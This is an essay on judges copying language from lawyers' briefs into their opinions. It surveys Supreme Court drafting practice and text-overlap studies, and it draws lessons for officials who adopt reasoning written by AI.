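# Judges Who Copy from Briefs: What the Record Suggests About Officials Adopting AI-Written Reasoning

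## How judges come to use other people's words

In a judicial opinion, a court announces its decision and gives its reasons. A judge signs the opinion, and lawyers, other courts and the public take the reasoning to be the judge's own, but much of the wording often comes from other people. Lawyers for each side submit written arguments, and in trial courts they may also submit draft rulings. Assistants in the judge's office write memos and first drafts. Judges borrow from all of these, taking anything from a phrase to most of a judgment, and they seldom mark what they have borrowed.

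Courts therefore offer evidence on when officials issue someone else's finished reasoning under their own names, and what follows when they do. The reasoning may now come from a language model, software that can produce a legal analysis in seconds. Judges' copying from litigants provides a long, measurable record, though it may or may not predict what officials do with a model's analysis.

### From the briefs to the signed opinion

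*Supreme Court Procedures*, a guide for students from the federal judiciary, describes how written arguments reach the US Supreme Court. The side that lost in the lower court files a brief, its written argument to the justices, and the side that won files one in response. Lawyers call these merits briefs because each side uses them to argue how the Court should decide the case. Each may run to 50 pages, and shorter replies follow. Groups with no direct stake in the case can ask permission to file an amicus brief (from the Latin for "friend of the court") to try to inform or persuade the justices. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, can file a brief even when the government is not a party. The justices also have the lower court's opinion, which already analyzes the dispute, so they have at least three complete accounts of the case before anyone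 at the Court starts writing.

After oral argument, the justices meet alone. Each gives a view, the Chief Justice first and the rest by seniority, and they vote in the same order. The Chief Justice then assigns the opinion to someone in the majority. If the Chief Justice is in dissent, the most senior justice in the majority assigns it. Whoever drafts the opinion therefore already knows the result and needs reasons that support it, and a majority must agree to everything the opinion says. A justice who accepts the result but not the rationale can write a separate concurring opinion. Occasionally, in a close case, a justice switches sides after reading the drafts, and the dissent becomes the opinion of the Court.

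A law clerk often writes the first draft of a judge's opinion. Each Supreme Court justice has three or four clerks, lawyers not long out of law school who do research and drafting, and judges in the lower federal courts have clerks too. The Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020) states, "Decision making remains exclusively your judge's responsibility", but judges vary widely in how much they write themselves. A clerk may prepare a bench memo, usually a page or two summarising the briefs, for the judge to use during oral argument. Later the clerk may write a longer memo on the whole case, which some judges like written as an opinion.

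The Center lists five steps for writing the opinion itself. The drafter becomes thoroughly familiar with both sides' arguments and discusses the structure, rationale and result with the judge, then does further research, plans which issues the court must decide, makes an outline, and writes. The Center tells clerks to annotate the briefs and refer back to them at every later stage, but not to trust them. Clerks should check that the cases the lawyers cite are relevant, look for controlling precedent that the lawyers missed, and expect the facts to be incomplete "or at least slanted in the party's favor". When lawyers cite a transcript or exhibit for a fact, the clerk should verify the citation before incorporating it, an instruction that makes sense only if clerks do incorporate what lawyers have written.

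Some judges give more direct instructions. Justice Potter Stewart might ask a clerk to write an opinion "along the lines of" one side's brief, according to a history of the Supreme Court's clerks cited in *All Copying Is Not Created Equal* (Feldman, 2016), a study of wording that the Court's opinions share with briefs. In such a case, the judge has chosen the reasons and the clerk has chosen the words, and an outsider who later finds the lawyers' sentences in the opinion can't tell whether the judge or the clerk decided to keep them.

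A trial judge sits alone and, when there is no jury, must decide what happened as well as what the law requires. The judge can set this out in short numbered paragraphs, as findings of fact and conclusions of law. Many judges ask the lawyers for proposed findings, a draft ruling that one side writes for the judge to sign, edit or reject. According to the Federal Judicial Center, some courts have the plaintiff's lawyer write the draft and the defendant's lawyer respond to it, while others want a draft from each side, and the court revises before it adopts anything. A judge who has already ruled from the bench may also ask the winner to write up the order, and the clerk then checks that the losing side agrees that it matches the ruling. But some judges have signed one side's draft word for word.

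### Words, reasons and outcomes

Saying that a judge "adopted" a brief can mean several things. Suppose a lease requires a tenant to give thirty days' notice "in writing" before moving out. The tenant sends a text message, leaves, and sues when the landlord keeps the deposit. Her lawyer argues in the brief that the clause exists to give both sides a record, that a text message provides one, and that the tenant should therefore get her deposit back.

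One judge might copy the paragraph in which the tenant's lawyer sets out who sent what and when, and then rule for the landlord on the ground that "in writing" means on paper. This judge has taken the tenant's words, but not her reasons or her outcome. Another judge might agree, in his own words, that a text message counts because it leaves a record, but rule for the landlord because the tenant sent it only twenty days before leaving. He has taken only the tenant's reasons. A third judge might order the landlord to repay the deposit because he replied "fine, leave the keys with the neighbour" and so gave up any objection to the notice. The tenant then gets the outcome she asked for, but for a reason her lawyer never proposed.

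In real cases the three tend to occur together. Richmond (2013), in *Unoriginal Sin*, an article on judicial plagiarism, imagines an employment discrimination case in which the employer asks the judge to end the suit without a trial. The judge agrees, takes the facts from the employer's statement of them, and copies the employer's legal argument, changing little beyond punctuation and verb tenses. The employer's lawyers have supplied the words, the reasons and the outcome. But a reader can't tell from the opinion whether the judge found the argument persuasive and copied it to save time, or decided for the employer on some other ground and used the argument because it was available.

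Words can't always be separated from reasons as easily as in the lease example. In *A Lecture on Appellate Advocacy*, the Chicago law professor Karl Llewellyn (1962) illustrated this with a well-known contract case. A fashion designer had given a man the exclusive right to market her endorsement, then endorsed goods without his knowledge. She argued that there was no contract because he had never promised to do anything. Llewellyn first read out the facts as stated by Benjamin Cardozo, the judge who decided for the man. In Cardozo's telling, she "styles herself 'a creator of fashions'", and the arrangement sounds like a binding deal before he discusses any law. Llewellyn then retold the facts for the other side. Now the man was "a marketer eager for profit, but chary of risk", who had drafted the agreement himself and left out any obligation of his own. Each version makes its result feel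 like the only possible one. A judge who copies only a lawyer's statement of facts may therefore be adopting much of the argument as well.

The distinction also limits what comparing documents can show. Software that looks for text reuse, the same or nearly the same wording in two documents, can't find an argument that a judge has borrowed and rewritten, even though that judge can owe more to the brief than one who copies its wording. Feldman gives the example of Cardozo, who sometimes started from the language of a brief and changed the words.

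### What the reasons are for

A one-word ruling can settle a dispute, and US trial judges sometimes write only "Granted" or "Denied" on routine motions. But they are expected to explain most important decisions, and the explanation has several audiences.

The losing side is the most obvious reader. People who have lost want to see that the judge heard their case and had an answer to it. The Federal Judicial Center therefore asks clerks who check a draft to make sure it states the losing side's facts and arguments and deals with them adequately. An appeal court is another reader. In the US federal system, appeal judges decide questions of law afresh, but they defer to a trial judge's findings of fact unless those are clearly wrong. This deference assumes that the trial judge heard the witnesses and weighed what they said, and the written findings are the main evidence that the judge did so.

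Later courts and lawyers read an opinion as a source of law, with less interest in the parties, and they may quote and argue over its phrasing for decades. In an interview that Feldman quotes, Justice Antonin Scalia said that who wins an appeal is not what matters: "The important part is the opinion." In his view, a court that reaches the right result for the wrong reason has done everything wrong, because other courts will apply the reason. The source of the wording therefore has some importance, since a sentence that a lawyer wrote to win one case can become a rule for people the lawyer never had in mind once a high court adopts it.

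Writing out reasons may also help judges test their own thinking. ABlawg (2012), the University of Calgary law faculty's blog, warns that copying can remove the discipline of having to articulate a line of analysis. People who try to write up a firm opinion sometimes find that they can't, and a judge who pastes in an argument skips that test. It is hard to know how often the test changes a judge's mind, but some justices switch votes over a draft, which suggests that it sometimes does.

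### Why copying from briefs is normally acceptable

Plagiarism ordinarily means passing off another person's words or ideas as one's own, and a judge who copies from a brief without saying so seems to fit that definition. Richmond collects many cases in which courts rebuked, fined or disciplined lawyers for unattributed copying. In one, a judge cut a lawyer's fee award by 90 percent for copying large parts of his briefs from judicial opinions. Judges who copy from briefs draw much less criticism. The ABA Journal's *Study Shows When Justices Use Parties' Words in Their Own Opinions* states at the outset that "No one is accusing federal judges of plagiarizing".

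Judges use other people's words mainly because lawyers want them to. Llewellyn advised lawyers in Indiana that somewhere in the brief they should "offer the court something that it can lift, verbatim, into the opinion". He took the idea from the New Hampshire judge Frank Kenison, who recommended a passage headed "A suggested rationale for this case" that would deal with all the earlier authority and apply it to the case. Llewellyn thought that in any appeal worth bringing a competent lawyer could build a technically perfect case for either side, and that judges chose between the two by their sense of what was right and decent. He wanted oral argument to make the judges feel that the client ought to win and to get them to read the brief, which would let them decide that way "with no qualms of legal conscience". On this account, a judge who copies the passage has usually already chosen a side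 and is using the lawyer's words to justify the choice.

Lawyers still teach students to write briefs that a court could copy. Richmond quotes a law professor who tells first-year students that he knew he had written the best brief he could when the court's opinion was "directly cut-and-pasted" from it. Richmond also quotes a former federal appeals court clerk who found that the best briefs read almost like judicial opinions. Defenders of copying can add that many courts require electronic briefs, and that any lawyer who files one knows how easily the text can be reused.

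Legal work in general also puts little value on originality. *Plagiarism Pedagogy* (2021), which argues that law schools should teach copying as a skill, points out that lawyers reuse contracts they know to be enforceable so that their own will be too, and that litigators copy winning briefs instead of billing clients to reinvent them. It calls judges "the most prolific plagiarists of all". Workload is another reason judges copy. "Judges are busy", Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote for the Supreme Court of Canada in *Cojocaru*, as quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Licence to copy?*. The case concerned a trial judge who had copied most of a medical negligence judgment from the winning side. McLachlin called judicial copying "a longstanding and accepted practice", but York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) notes that she said the Court was not deciding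 whether the practice was good.

Richmond thinks the argument from consent misses the point. Nobody worries about bias when one lawyer copies another, because lawyers are supposed to be partisan, but a judge is supposed to be impartial, and the winner's pleasure at seeing the brief reappear doesn't show that the judge was. The losing lawyers may have submitted their own draft hoping the judge would copy it, but they may equally have expected the judge to use both drafts as a guide to an independent analysis. They certainly did not agree to let an opponent's careless or exaggerated draft through unchecked, and most of their clients don't know the practice exists. Copying can also narrow the judge's choices. The truth about a disputed event may lie in a version that neither side put forward, and a judge who already has two finished drafts has little incentive to construct it.

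This seems right but incomplete. Consent answers the complaint that the judge took something belonging to the lawyer, which is what the word "plagiarism" brings to mind. The loser has a different complaint, that perhaps nobody impartial ever thought the case through, and the winning lawyer can't waive that. Richmond would therefore treat copying as misconduct only when someone can show that the copied text does not reflect the court's independent judgment. That is hard to show, because a pasted paragraph looks the same whether the judge spent a week testing it or never read it closely.

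## How much of an opinion comes from the briefs

Anyone who has both the brief and the opinion can find a pasted paragraph, though it may not show how closely the judge read it. Since about 2008, political scientists have compared briefs and opinions in bulk for the US Supreme Court, using WCopyfind, an open-source program that Lou Bloomfield wrote to detect plagiarism by college students. They find that, on average, about a tenth of the words in a majority opinion also appear, in the same order, in any one party's merits brief. The program also counts matches that occur because lawyers and justices quote the same statute, precedents and trial record, so this figure doesn't show that the Court took a tenth of its opinion from that brief.

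### Counting matched words

WCopyfind compares two texts at a time, and the user decides what counts as a match. The Supreme Court studies use much the same settings, which Feldman explains in detail. With these settings, the program ignores capital letters and punctuation and looks for runs of at least six identical words in the same order. "The Court of Appeals held that" is long enough to count, but "the Court of Appeals held" is one word short.

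People change text as they copy it, even when they quote. *CLERC* (2024), which presents a dataset for testing legal search tools, took direct quotations of earlier cases from case documents and searched for the exact words, but found only 16 percent of the quotations. In at least a quarter of them, the writer had altered something with square brackets. To catch altered copying, WCopyfind can skip up to two non-matching words to join matching stretches, as long as at least 80 percent of the words in the joined phrase match.

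The program then reports how many words matched and what percentage of the opinion they make up. Feldman (2016), in *Counting on Quality*, calls this percentage the brief's overlap score:

overlap score = 100 × matched words ÷ total words in the opinion

If 500 words of a 5,000-word opinion match, the brief scores 10 percent, however long the brief is.

Feldman takes an example from *FERC v. Mississippi*, a 1982 case in which Mississippi challenged a federal law on electricity and gas. The Solicitor General filed a brief defending the law, and Justice Harry Blackmun wrote the opinion upholding it. Both explained what had been going wrong in the electricity industry. Their sentences line up like this:

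| Solicitor General's brief | Blackmun's opinion | Matching words |
|---|---|---|
| electric | electricity | 0 |
| utilities were plagued with | the same | 4 |
| skyrocketing fuel | increasing | 0 |
| costs and decreasing efficiency in the use of their generating | the same | 10 |
| capacity; both | capacities; each | 0 |
| of these factors had an adverse effect … and on the economy | the same | 15 |
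| (sentence ends) | as a whole | 0 |

The stretches of ten and fifteen words are long enough to count on their own. The opening four words are too few to count alone, but the program can skip "increasing" and join them to the words that follow. In total, 29 of the 36 words in the Court's sentence match. Blackmun, or one of his clerks, toned down "skyrocketing" and changed little else in the government's sentence, without mentioning its source.

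The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, and small edits can change the count. In another passage, the brief and the opinion both call the law "part of a package of legislation" and say the package was "designed to combat the nationwide energy crisis", but Blackmun inserted "approved the same day" between the two phrases. The program cannot skip four extra words, so it treats the passage as two pieces, one of six words and one of seven. Both count, but the shorter piece would not have counted if Blackmun had changed a single word in it.

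### What the counts found

In *The Supreme Court and Opinion Content* (2008), political scientist Pamela Corley compared the majority opinions of the 2002 through 2004 terms with the merits briefs. The opinions took an average of 9.8 percent of their language from a party's brief, according to *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content* (Collins, Corley and Hamner, 2015). The highest figure was 41 percent, for an opinion by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, according to a summary of the study relayed in *How Much Do Supreme Court Opinions Borrow from the Briefs?*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

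Feldman assembled a much larger collection, 9,498 merits briefs from the 1946 through 2013 terms, and found an average overlap of 9.55 percent per brief. That is reassuringly close to the result of the count covering three terms. But both counts used the same program at much the same settings, so they would share its errors.

Amicus briefs score far lower. Collins and colleagues compared 2,016 of them with 229 majority opinions from the 2002 to 2004 terms and found a mean of 2.7 percent. By their estimate of about 110 words per percentage point, that is around 300 words of an average opinion. For 21 percent of the briefs, the program found no match. The highest score was 35 percent, for a federal government brief in a case about Connecticut's public safety department. Collins and colleagues think the low average makes sense because the parties and the lower courts build the record of a case,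 while outside groups usually join only when it reaches the Supreme Court.

The figure for lower court opinions falls in between. Calvin, Collins and Corley (2009), in *Lower Court Influence on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content*, compared 128 Supreme Court opinions from those terms with the federal rulings under review, usually two or three per case, and found a mean overlap of 4.3 percent. They also set a minimum match of 100 characters, which the other studies don't list. Six words are usually much shorter than that, so the lower courts' figure may be a little low compared with the others.

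Adding these numbers up may not give a reliable total. An average case in these studies has two parties' briefs at nearly 10 percent each, about nine amicus briefs at 2.7 percent each, and two or three lower-court opinions at 4.3 percent each. The sum is about 55 percent, which would mean that the justices and their clerks write less than half of what they publish.

The sum is wrong because the program compares the opinion with each document separately. If both sides and the opinion quote the same forty words of a statute, those words count toward the petitioner's score and the respondent's, and again for each amicus brief that quotes them. Empirical SCOTUS, Feldman's blog on the Court, lists two filings by the same side in *Shapiro v. McManus*, the petition asking the justices to take the case and the later merits brief. They overlap with the opinion by 16 and 19 percent. The lawyers almost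 certainly reused much of their petition in the brief, so the two together account for much less than 35 percent of the opinion.

Separate scores for two briefs give only a range for how much of the opinion they cover together. If two merits briefs average 9.55 percent, their combined share is at least 9.55 percent, if they match exactly the same words, and at most 19.1 percent, if they have no matched words in common. Finding the true figure would require marking every matched word in the opinion and counting each one once. Collins and colleagues say that their software can't isolate the share of an opinion that comes only from amicus briefs, and that with almost 40,000 comparisons they could not have worked it out by hand.

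### The argument over Justice Thomas

In August 2015, Liptak (2015) reported in the New York Times article *A Justice of Few Words, a Number of Them Others* that Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinions contained language from briefs "at unusually high rates". Thomas had the highest average on the Court at the time, 11.3 percent, and Justice Elena Kagan had the lowest, 7.1 percent.

Orin Kerr, a law professor who had clerked at the Court, replied that the data did not show Thomas to be an outlier. Jaltcoh's *The New York Times misrepresents Justice Thomas's writing* (2015) reprints Kerr's list, which has Justice Sonia Sotomayor at 11.04 percent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg at 10.55, and everyone else except Kagan between 7.5 and 9.5. Kerr called the gap between Thomas and Sotomayor, 2.5 words in every thousand, "a rounding error" and said that one short quotation from a precedent would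 probably account for it. About a week after the article ran, according to Reason's *Another Day, Another Bogus New York Times Attack on Clarence Thomas*, the newspaper's public editor conceded that the article's overall impression "may well have overstated the case".

Kerr was right about the averages, but Liptak also reported that nine majority opinions in the previous decade had shared a quarter or more of their language with one party's brief, and that Thomas had signed five of them. Liptak offered an explanation other than laziness. Thomas's views on major questions often can't attract a majority, so he tends to get the technical tax, bankruptcy, pension and patent cases that the justices call dogs. Opinions in those cases are short and quote statutes heavily. Thomas's seven majority opinions in the 2014 term averaged 12 pages. A 300-word quotation makes up 10 percent of a 3,000-word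 opinion but only 3 percent of a 10,000-word one, so a justice who writes short opinions will have a higher percentage of shared language for the same amount of quotation.

Josh Blackman (2015), a law professor, linked Kagan's low score to the way she works. She has said that she treats a clerk's first draft as a "springboard" and then writes a second draft that is "98 percent mine". The link is plausible, but her score came from only 23 cases.

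National Review had a more basic complaint, that none of the passages Feldman used to illustrate his method looks like cribbing, even though they all raise the score. The passages all came from a 2014 opinion by Ginsburg, *Lawson v. FMR*. In one, Ginsburg quoted the petitioners' brief, with a citation, to report what they alleged. Another was taken from a Senate report and another from the statute in dispute.

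### From one pamphlet to the "Lifted" opinions

The highest score in Feldman's collection, 59 percent, belongs to *Ashton v. Kentucky* (1966), a short opinion by Justice William O. Douglas. The case arose from a libel prosecution over a pamphlet. Feldman reports that 850 of the opinion's 1,430 words match the petitioner's brief. But 434 of those words are one unbroken quotation from the pamphlet that also appears in the brief. Without that quotation, 416 matched words remain, and the score falls to 29 percent.

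Much of the rest is also quotation, mainly from earlier cases. Those matches may still reflect some influence from the briefs. Douglas and the petitioner's lawyers both quoted *Cantwell v. Connecticut*, an earlier decision that criticized a vaguely worded offense. Kentucky's lawyers left out the comparison to *Cantwell* because it didn't help them. A justice who quotes a precedent that one side chose may have taken it from that side's brief or may already have known it.

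To separate such cases from real borrowing, Feldman read many pairs of briefs and opinions and drew two lines, one at 33 percent of the opinion and one at 1,000 matched words. They produce four types:

| Type | Share of the opinion | Matched words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifted | High | High | *Lewis v. United States*: 40%, 1,036 words |
| Common Source | High | Low | *Ashton v. Kentucky*: 59%, 850 words |
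| Shared Understanding | Low | High | *Graham v. Florida*: 12%, 1,327 words |
| Traditional Impact | Low | Low | Most opinions |

The names describe what Feldman usually found in each group. In a Common Source opinion, the brief and the Court mostly quote the same material. In a Shared Understanding opinion, the matches are scattered through a long text, and most are citations to the same precedents. In *Graham*, which concerned life sentences for juveniles, the shared wording was central to the Court's reasoning, but the Court and the brief's writer had both taken it from an earlier case.

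He offers the types as a rough guide, and some opinions are plainly misclassified. *Bulova Watch Company v. United States*, a 1961 tax case, shares 48 percent of its language with the Solicitor General's brief. It counts as Common Source because only 861 words match, yet Justice Charles Whittaker took over the government's argument about which of two statutes came first, including a remark about one word "of no possible significance". Thomas's opinion in *Marx v. General Revenue Corporation* (2013) shares 25 percent, which is below the percentage threshold, though it contains a long list of statutes that follows the winning brief's list almost item by item.

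Lifted opinions are rare, and Feldman found only 22 in 68 terms, including one that, at 32 percent, falls slightly below his cut-off. Blackmun wrote twelve of them, and no other justice wrote more than two. The Solicitor General's office wrote the matching brief in twenty. The most recent Lifted opinion dates from 1993. No Lifted opinion passes both thresholds with both parties' briefs. Shared quotations are therefore a poor explanation for the overlap, because both sides would normally quote the same statute and record. When Feldman compared each opinion's account of the facts and discussion of the law with the brief separately, the discussion of the law was the closer match in nine of the 22.

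In *Lewis v. United States* (1980), the borrowed text was argument. Federal law barred people with felony convictions from having guns. Lewis had no lawyer in the case that led to his conviction, so the conviction was arguably invalid, and several precedents had stopped courts from relying on such convictions. To get around those precedents, the government argued in its brief that they depended on whether the old conviction was reliable, whereas the gun laws "focus on the mere fact of conviction, regardless of its reliability". Justice Blackmun wrote in the Court's opinion that the gun laws "focus not on reliability, but on the mere fact of conviction".

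The brief also argued that legislatures may bar felons from activities "far more fundamental" than having a gun, and cited one case about voting, one about waterfront jobs and one about practicing medicine. Blackmun used the same phrase and cited the same three cases in the same order. The Court adopted the government's way of handling an awkward line of precedent, and unless a lower court had already drawn the distinction in these words, the wording very likely came from the brief.

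No opinion since 1993 has counted as Lifted, but the threshold may explain part of the change. Opinions have grown longer, as Feldman notes, so it takes more matched words to reach 33 percent. *Graham*, at roughly 11,000 words, would need more than 3,600. A modern opinion could contain as much copied argument as *Lewis* and still count as Shared Understanding.

But the kind of text that matches also seems to have changed. For Empirical SCOTUS, Feldman compared every signed opinion from argued cases in the term that ended in mid-2016 with every brief in its case. Most of the 1,252 comparisons showed an overlap of 0 to 1 percent, and only 36 reached 10 percent. The highest was 22 percent, for a government brief in a case brought by the Menominee Tribe. Most of the shared language consisted of citations, quotations and facts from the lower courts' records. Feldman wrote that he saw little evidence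 that the Court had lifted original prose under Chief Justices William Rehnquist and John Roberts. That can't be quite right for Rehnquist's early years, since six of the 22 Lifted opinions date from the 1986 to 1993 terms, but his two studies agree on the period since then.

### What a match cannot show

The program can miss most of a shared point when it is reworded. In *Lawson*, both the respondent's brief and the Court's opinion state that professionals at firms dealing with public companies can lose the right to appear before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Feldman shows that the program marked only seven words of this point, "banned from further practice before the SEC".

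Other measures handle rewording better because they ignore word order. One common method counts how often each word appears in each document and calculates the cosine between the two lists of counts. The cosine runs from 0, when the documents have no words in common, to 1, when they use the same words in the same proportions. Suppose the lawyer in the lease dispute writes "the tenant gave written notice because a text leaves a record", and the judge writes "a text leaves a record, so the tenant gave written notice". The longest run that the two sentences share is five words, so WCopyfind scores the match as zero. To get the cosine, one multiplies the two counts for each word and adds the results. "A" appears twice in each sentence and contributes four, and eight other shared words contribute one each, for a total of twelve. One then divides by the product of the two lists' lengths, where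 a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. Both lengths are √13, so the cosine is 12/13, or about 0.92.

Researchers usually weight the words first, using tf-idf (term frequency times inverse document frequency). This multiplies a word's count by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. A word such as "a", which appears in every document, gets a weight of log(1), or zero. A rarer word such as "tenant" gets a higher weight. The comparison then depends mostly on the words that distinguish one case from another.

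Comparing word counts can't distinguish a brief that the judge followed from one that merely discusses the same dispute. The landlord's lawyer might write "a text leaves no record, so the tenant never gave written notice", and that sentence would also score high against the judge's, although it argues the opposite. The method also misses synonyms unless researchers replace word counts with some representation of meaning. *The Influence of Unique Information in Briefs on Supreme Court Opinion Content* uses newer measures from natural language processing to trace information from briefs into opinions, but most published overlap figures still come from WCopyfind.

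Shared sources distort the count in the other direction, as the pamphlet in *Ashton* did. Collins and colleagues argue that if the matches came merely from the natural way to describe a legal issue, nearly every amicus brief should produce some, yet a fifth produced none. This is a reasonable reply to the worry about stock phrases, but it is weaker for merits briefs, which must set out the facts and the statute in every case.

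A match may also come from a passage that the Court quotes to disagree with it. Collins and colleagues checked this by drawing 60 amicus briefs at random and reading the paragraph around each matched phrase. The justices had used only 7 of the 1,032 phrases to reject the argument. But the researchers explain that this result shouldn't carry over to the parties' briefs, because a justice who dislikes an amicus brief can ignore it, while the losing side expects an answer. In *Kloeckner v. Solis* (2012), one of Feldman's examples of Traditional Impact, the Court ruled against the government but twice quoted its brief, with attribution. In *Nichols v. United States*, which is on Empirical SCOTUS's 2016 list, the opinion overlapped by 16 percent with the brief for Nichols, who won, and by 17 percent with the brief for the government, which lost. Nobody has published a similar check of merits briefs,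 which seems to be the most useful study missing from this literature.

Words that clearly come from the winner's brief may not have persuaded anyone, because the justices vote before anyone drafts the opinion. A brief may also change a justice's mind before the vote and leave no trace in an opinion that the justice writes from scratch. Calvin and colleagues make a related point about lower courts, writing that shared language doesn't establish cause because nobody can observe the opinion the Court would have written if the earlier text had been different.

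An overlap score is therefore better evidence about drafting than about deciding. This seriously limits its use for studying officials who use a language model, since the main worry is that the model will change what they decide. Drafting still matters, though. If Scalia was right that the opinion matters more than the result, then the government's lawyers made law in *Lewis* whether or not their brief changed any votes.

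### The missing count for trial courts

All of these figures come from the Supreme Court, where nine justices each have several clerks and far fewer cases than most judges. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes a summary of Corley's study by the law professor David Zaring, who guessed that the percentages would be higher in the appeals courts "and especially in the district courts", the federal trial courts. The ABA Journal repeated his guess, but he had no data for it, and no one seems to have published a comparison of briefs and opinions in trial courts since.

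Judges' comments about each other suggest that he was right. Liptak describes copying from briefs as commonplace among trial judges and quotes two appeals judges who disagree about it. Frank Easterbrook wrote in 1990 that his court disapproved of the practice, which he said "disguises the judge's reasons" and makes the court look like "an advocate's tool". William Jay Riley wrote in 2011 that a trial judge "is entitled to borrow from those briefs as she may see fit". Appeals judges probably wouldn't argue over a habit they seldom saw, but their remarks don't show how much text trial judges copy.

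The nearest recent work, *How Eviction Court Governs* (2026), measures the reuse of templates rather than copying from briefs. It groups agreements and orders from Philadelphia's eviction court that use the same template, to distinguish reusable forms from an individual lawyer's style. It also records which documents contain deadlines, payment plans, waivers and terms that can trigger a lockout. Text reuse in this busy trial court affects whether people keep their homes. But the documents are mostly bargains between landlords and tenants, with little or no judicial reasoning to compare with a brief. A count of copying in trial courts would face the same difficulty wherever judges rule in a single word.

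## What predicts copying

A judge writing an opinion needs an accurate account of the facts, the right quotations from statutes and precedents, and an argument that connects them to the result. A good brief already contains all of this, so copying from one saves effort. Justice Samuel Alito, in an interview that Feldman quotes, said that good writing "makes my job so much easier". In *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content*, Collins, Corley and Hamner similarly describe interest groups that file well-written briefs as subsidizing the justices' opinion writing.

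If judges copy mainly to save effort, they would copy most from briefs they can trust without much checking and reuse without much rewriting. They would copy less when a case is important enough to justify the extra work. If they copy mainly because they agree with a brief, they would copy much more from the winning side and from lawyers who share their politics. The statistical studies fit the effort explanation better, but several of the strongest patterns could also arise because briefs and opinions quote the same sources.

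### What a regression coefficient shows

Most of these studies use regression, which estimates how an outcome differs between cases that differ in one respect but match in every other respect the researcher measured. Feldman's outcome is the overlap score, and the coefficient for the Solicitor General in his main model is 4.0. If two briefs have the same writing-quality score, come from equally experienced lawyers, and support a petitioner who won, the model predicts that a brief from the Solicitor General will have an overlap score four percentage points higher than one from someone else. In a 5,000-word opinion, four percentage points is 200 words.

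The winning side's brief scores another 1.9 points higher, and the petitioner's brief another 1.1. Because the model adds these coefficients, a brief from the Solicitor General for a petitioner who won should score about seven points higher than an otherwise similar brief from a private lawyer for a respondent who lost.

These results don't show that a private lawyer would gain four points by getting the Solicitor General to sign the same brief. The government may appear more often in cases that depend on long statutes, which everyone quotes, and Feldman's model doesn't account for how much of an opinion is quotation. Chance alone would rarely produce a statistically significant coefficient, but the coefficient may still be small or have an unmeasured cause.

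Two briefs in the same case tend to have similar scores, and Feldman's model accounts for this. Differences between cases make up about 41 percent of the variation that his other measures leave unexplained. One would expect this if much of the matching text came from sources that both sides quote.

Collins and colleagues use a model designed for proportions and report effects as percentage changes, which can sound larger than they are. In their model, a typical amicus brief shares 1.8 percent of the opinion's language, so a 10 percent increase is less than 0.2 of a percentage point, or about 20 words. For anything measured on a scale, they report the effect of an increase of one standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical brief differs from the average.

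### Who wrote the brief

The Solicitor General's advantage is the largest in both studies. It is worth 4.0 points for a party's brief in Feldman's main model and 3.6 in an alternative version. Among amicus briefs, Collins and colleagues found that opinions shared 135 percent more language with the Solicitor General's than with others, raising the typical share from 1.8 to 4.3 percent, or by about 275 words. Both studies control for writing quality as measured by software, so better prose by that measure doesn't explain the gap.

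Trust may explain some of the copying. Justice Ginsburg said in an interview that even when she disagreed with the Solicitor General's argument, she knew the brief would give an honest account of the authorities. The office appears before the Court constantly, so a misleading citation would hurt it in many later cases, while a lawyer who appears once has less to lose. A clerk can therefore reuse the government's summary of a statute with less checking.

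Lawyers with more Supreme Court experience also have higher scores. Feldman measured experience as the logarithm of the number of merits briefs a lawyer had filed there, and each doubling of that number adds about 0.2 points. The gap in the raw averages is much larger, with 11.5 percent for lawyers with more than one brief and 8.4 percent for those with only one. Feldman attributes most of this gap to credibility, because the experienced lawyers' briefs were only slightly better written. By his coefficients, the difference in writing would account for less than a tenth of a point. But the experienced group includes the Solicitors General, so the raw gap overstates the effect of experience for other lawyers.

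The political scientists Morgan Hazelton and Rachael Hinkle studied more than 26,000 party and amicus briefs filed between 1984 and 2015 and found that former Solicitors General in private practice were no more persuasive than other lawyers who had appeared as often. The Solicitor General's advantage therefore seems to come from the office, or from having the government as a client.

Reputation helps private groups too. Collins and colleagues used a survey in which former Supreme Court clerks named the organizations whose amicus briefs they read more carefully. The nine groups named include the American Civil Liberties Union, the Chamber of Commerce and the labor federation AFL-CIO. Opinions shared 24 percent more language with these groups' briefs, a difference of half a percentage point.

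The two studies have opposite results for state governments. A state's brief as a party scores half a point lower than other parties' briefs in Feldman's model, while a state's amicus brief shares 13 percent more language with the court's opinion than other amicus briefs do in the model of Collins and colleagues. Both results could be right, because states choose when to file as an amicus but have to appear when someone challenges their laws, however weak their position or overworked their lawyers.

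How a lower court's judges are selected may also matter. In *State Court Influence on US Supreme Court Opinions*, Bowie and Savchak (2022) studied cases from 1995 to 2015 and found that appointed and elected state judges differed in their potential to influence the justices' wording.

### Clear writing

Feldman used software to measure writing quality in thousands of briefs. It counted passive verbs, lively words, and common filler words such as "the" and "of", and calculated average sentence length. He added a measure of how positive or negative the tone was and combined all five measures into one index. Each additional point on the index was associated with 0.8 percentage points more overlap. The 100 briefs with the highest scores had an average overlap of 10.3 percent, compared with 5.7 percent for the 100 with the lowest. Briefs with higher scores also won somewhat more often.

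Feldman gets an effect of more than fourfold by comparing the model's predictions at the two ends of the scale. The best and worst hundred briefs, which are also extreme cases, differ by less than twofold. When he tested the index alone on a random sample of 1,000 briefs, it accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in overlap. The Flesch reading-ease formula, which uses the length of words and sentences, accounted for 0.7 percent.

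When he entered the five ingredients separately, sentence length stood out. Each additional word in a brief's average sentence went with almost 0.3 points less overlap, so a brief that averaged 25 words a sentence would score about 1.4 points lower than one that averaged 20. Passive verbs and filler words also went with slightly less overlap, and a positive tone went with more. Lively language made no clear difference.

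Collins and colleagues also found more overlap with briefs that had shorter sentences, with a 6 percent increase for each standard deviation decrease in sentence length. Their other measure, cognitive clarity, comes from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that uses word lists to calculate how much of a text falls into different mental and emotional categories. They combined ten categories, including causation, tentativeness and negation, into a clarity score. An increase of one standard deviation in this score was associated with 13 percent more shared language, or about 30 words. Because the program only counts words, it would give a lucid argument and a jumble of the same words the same score.

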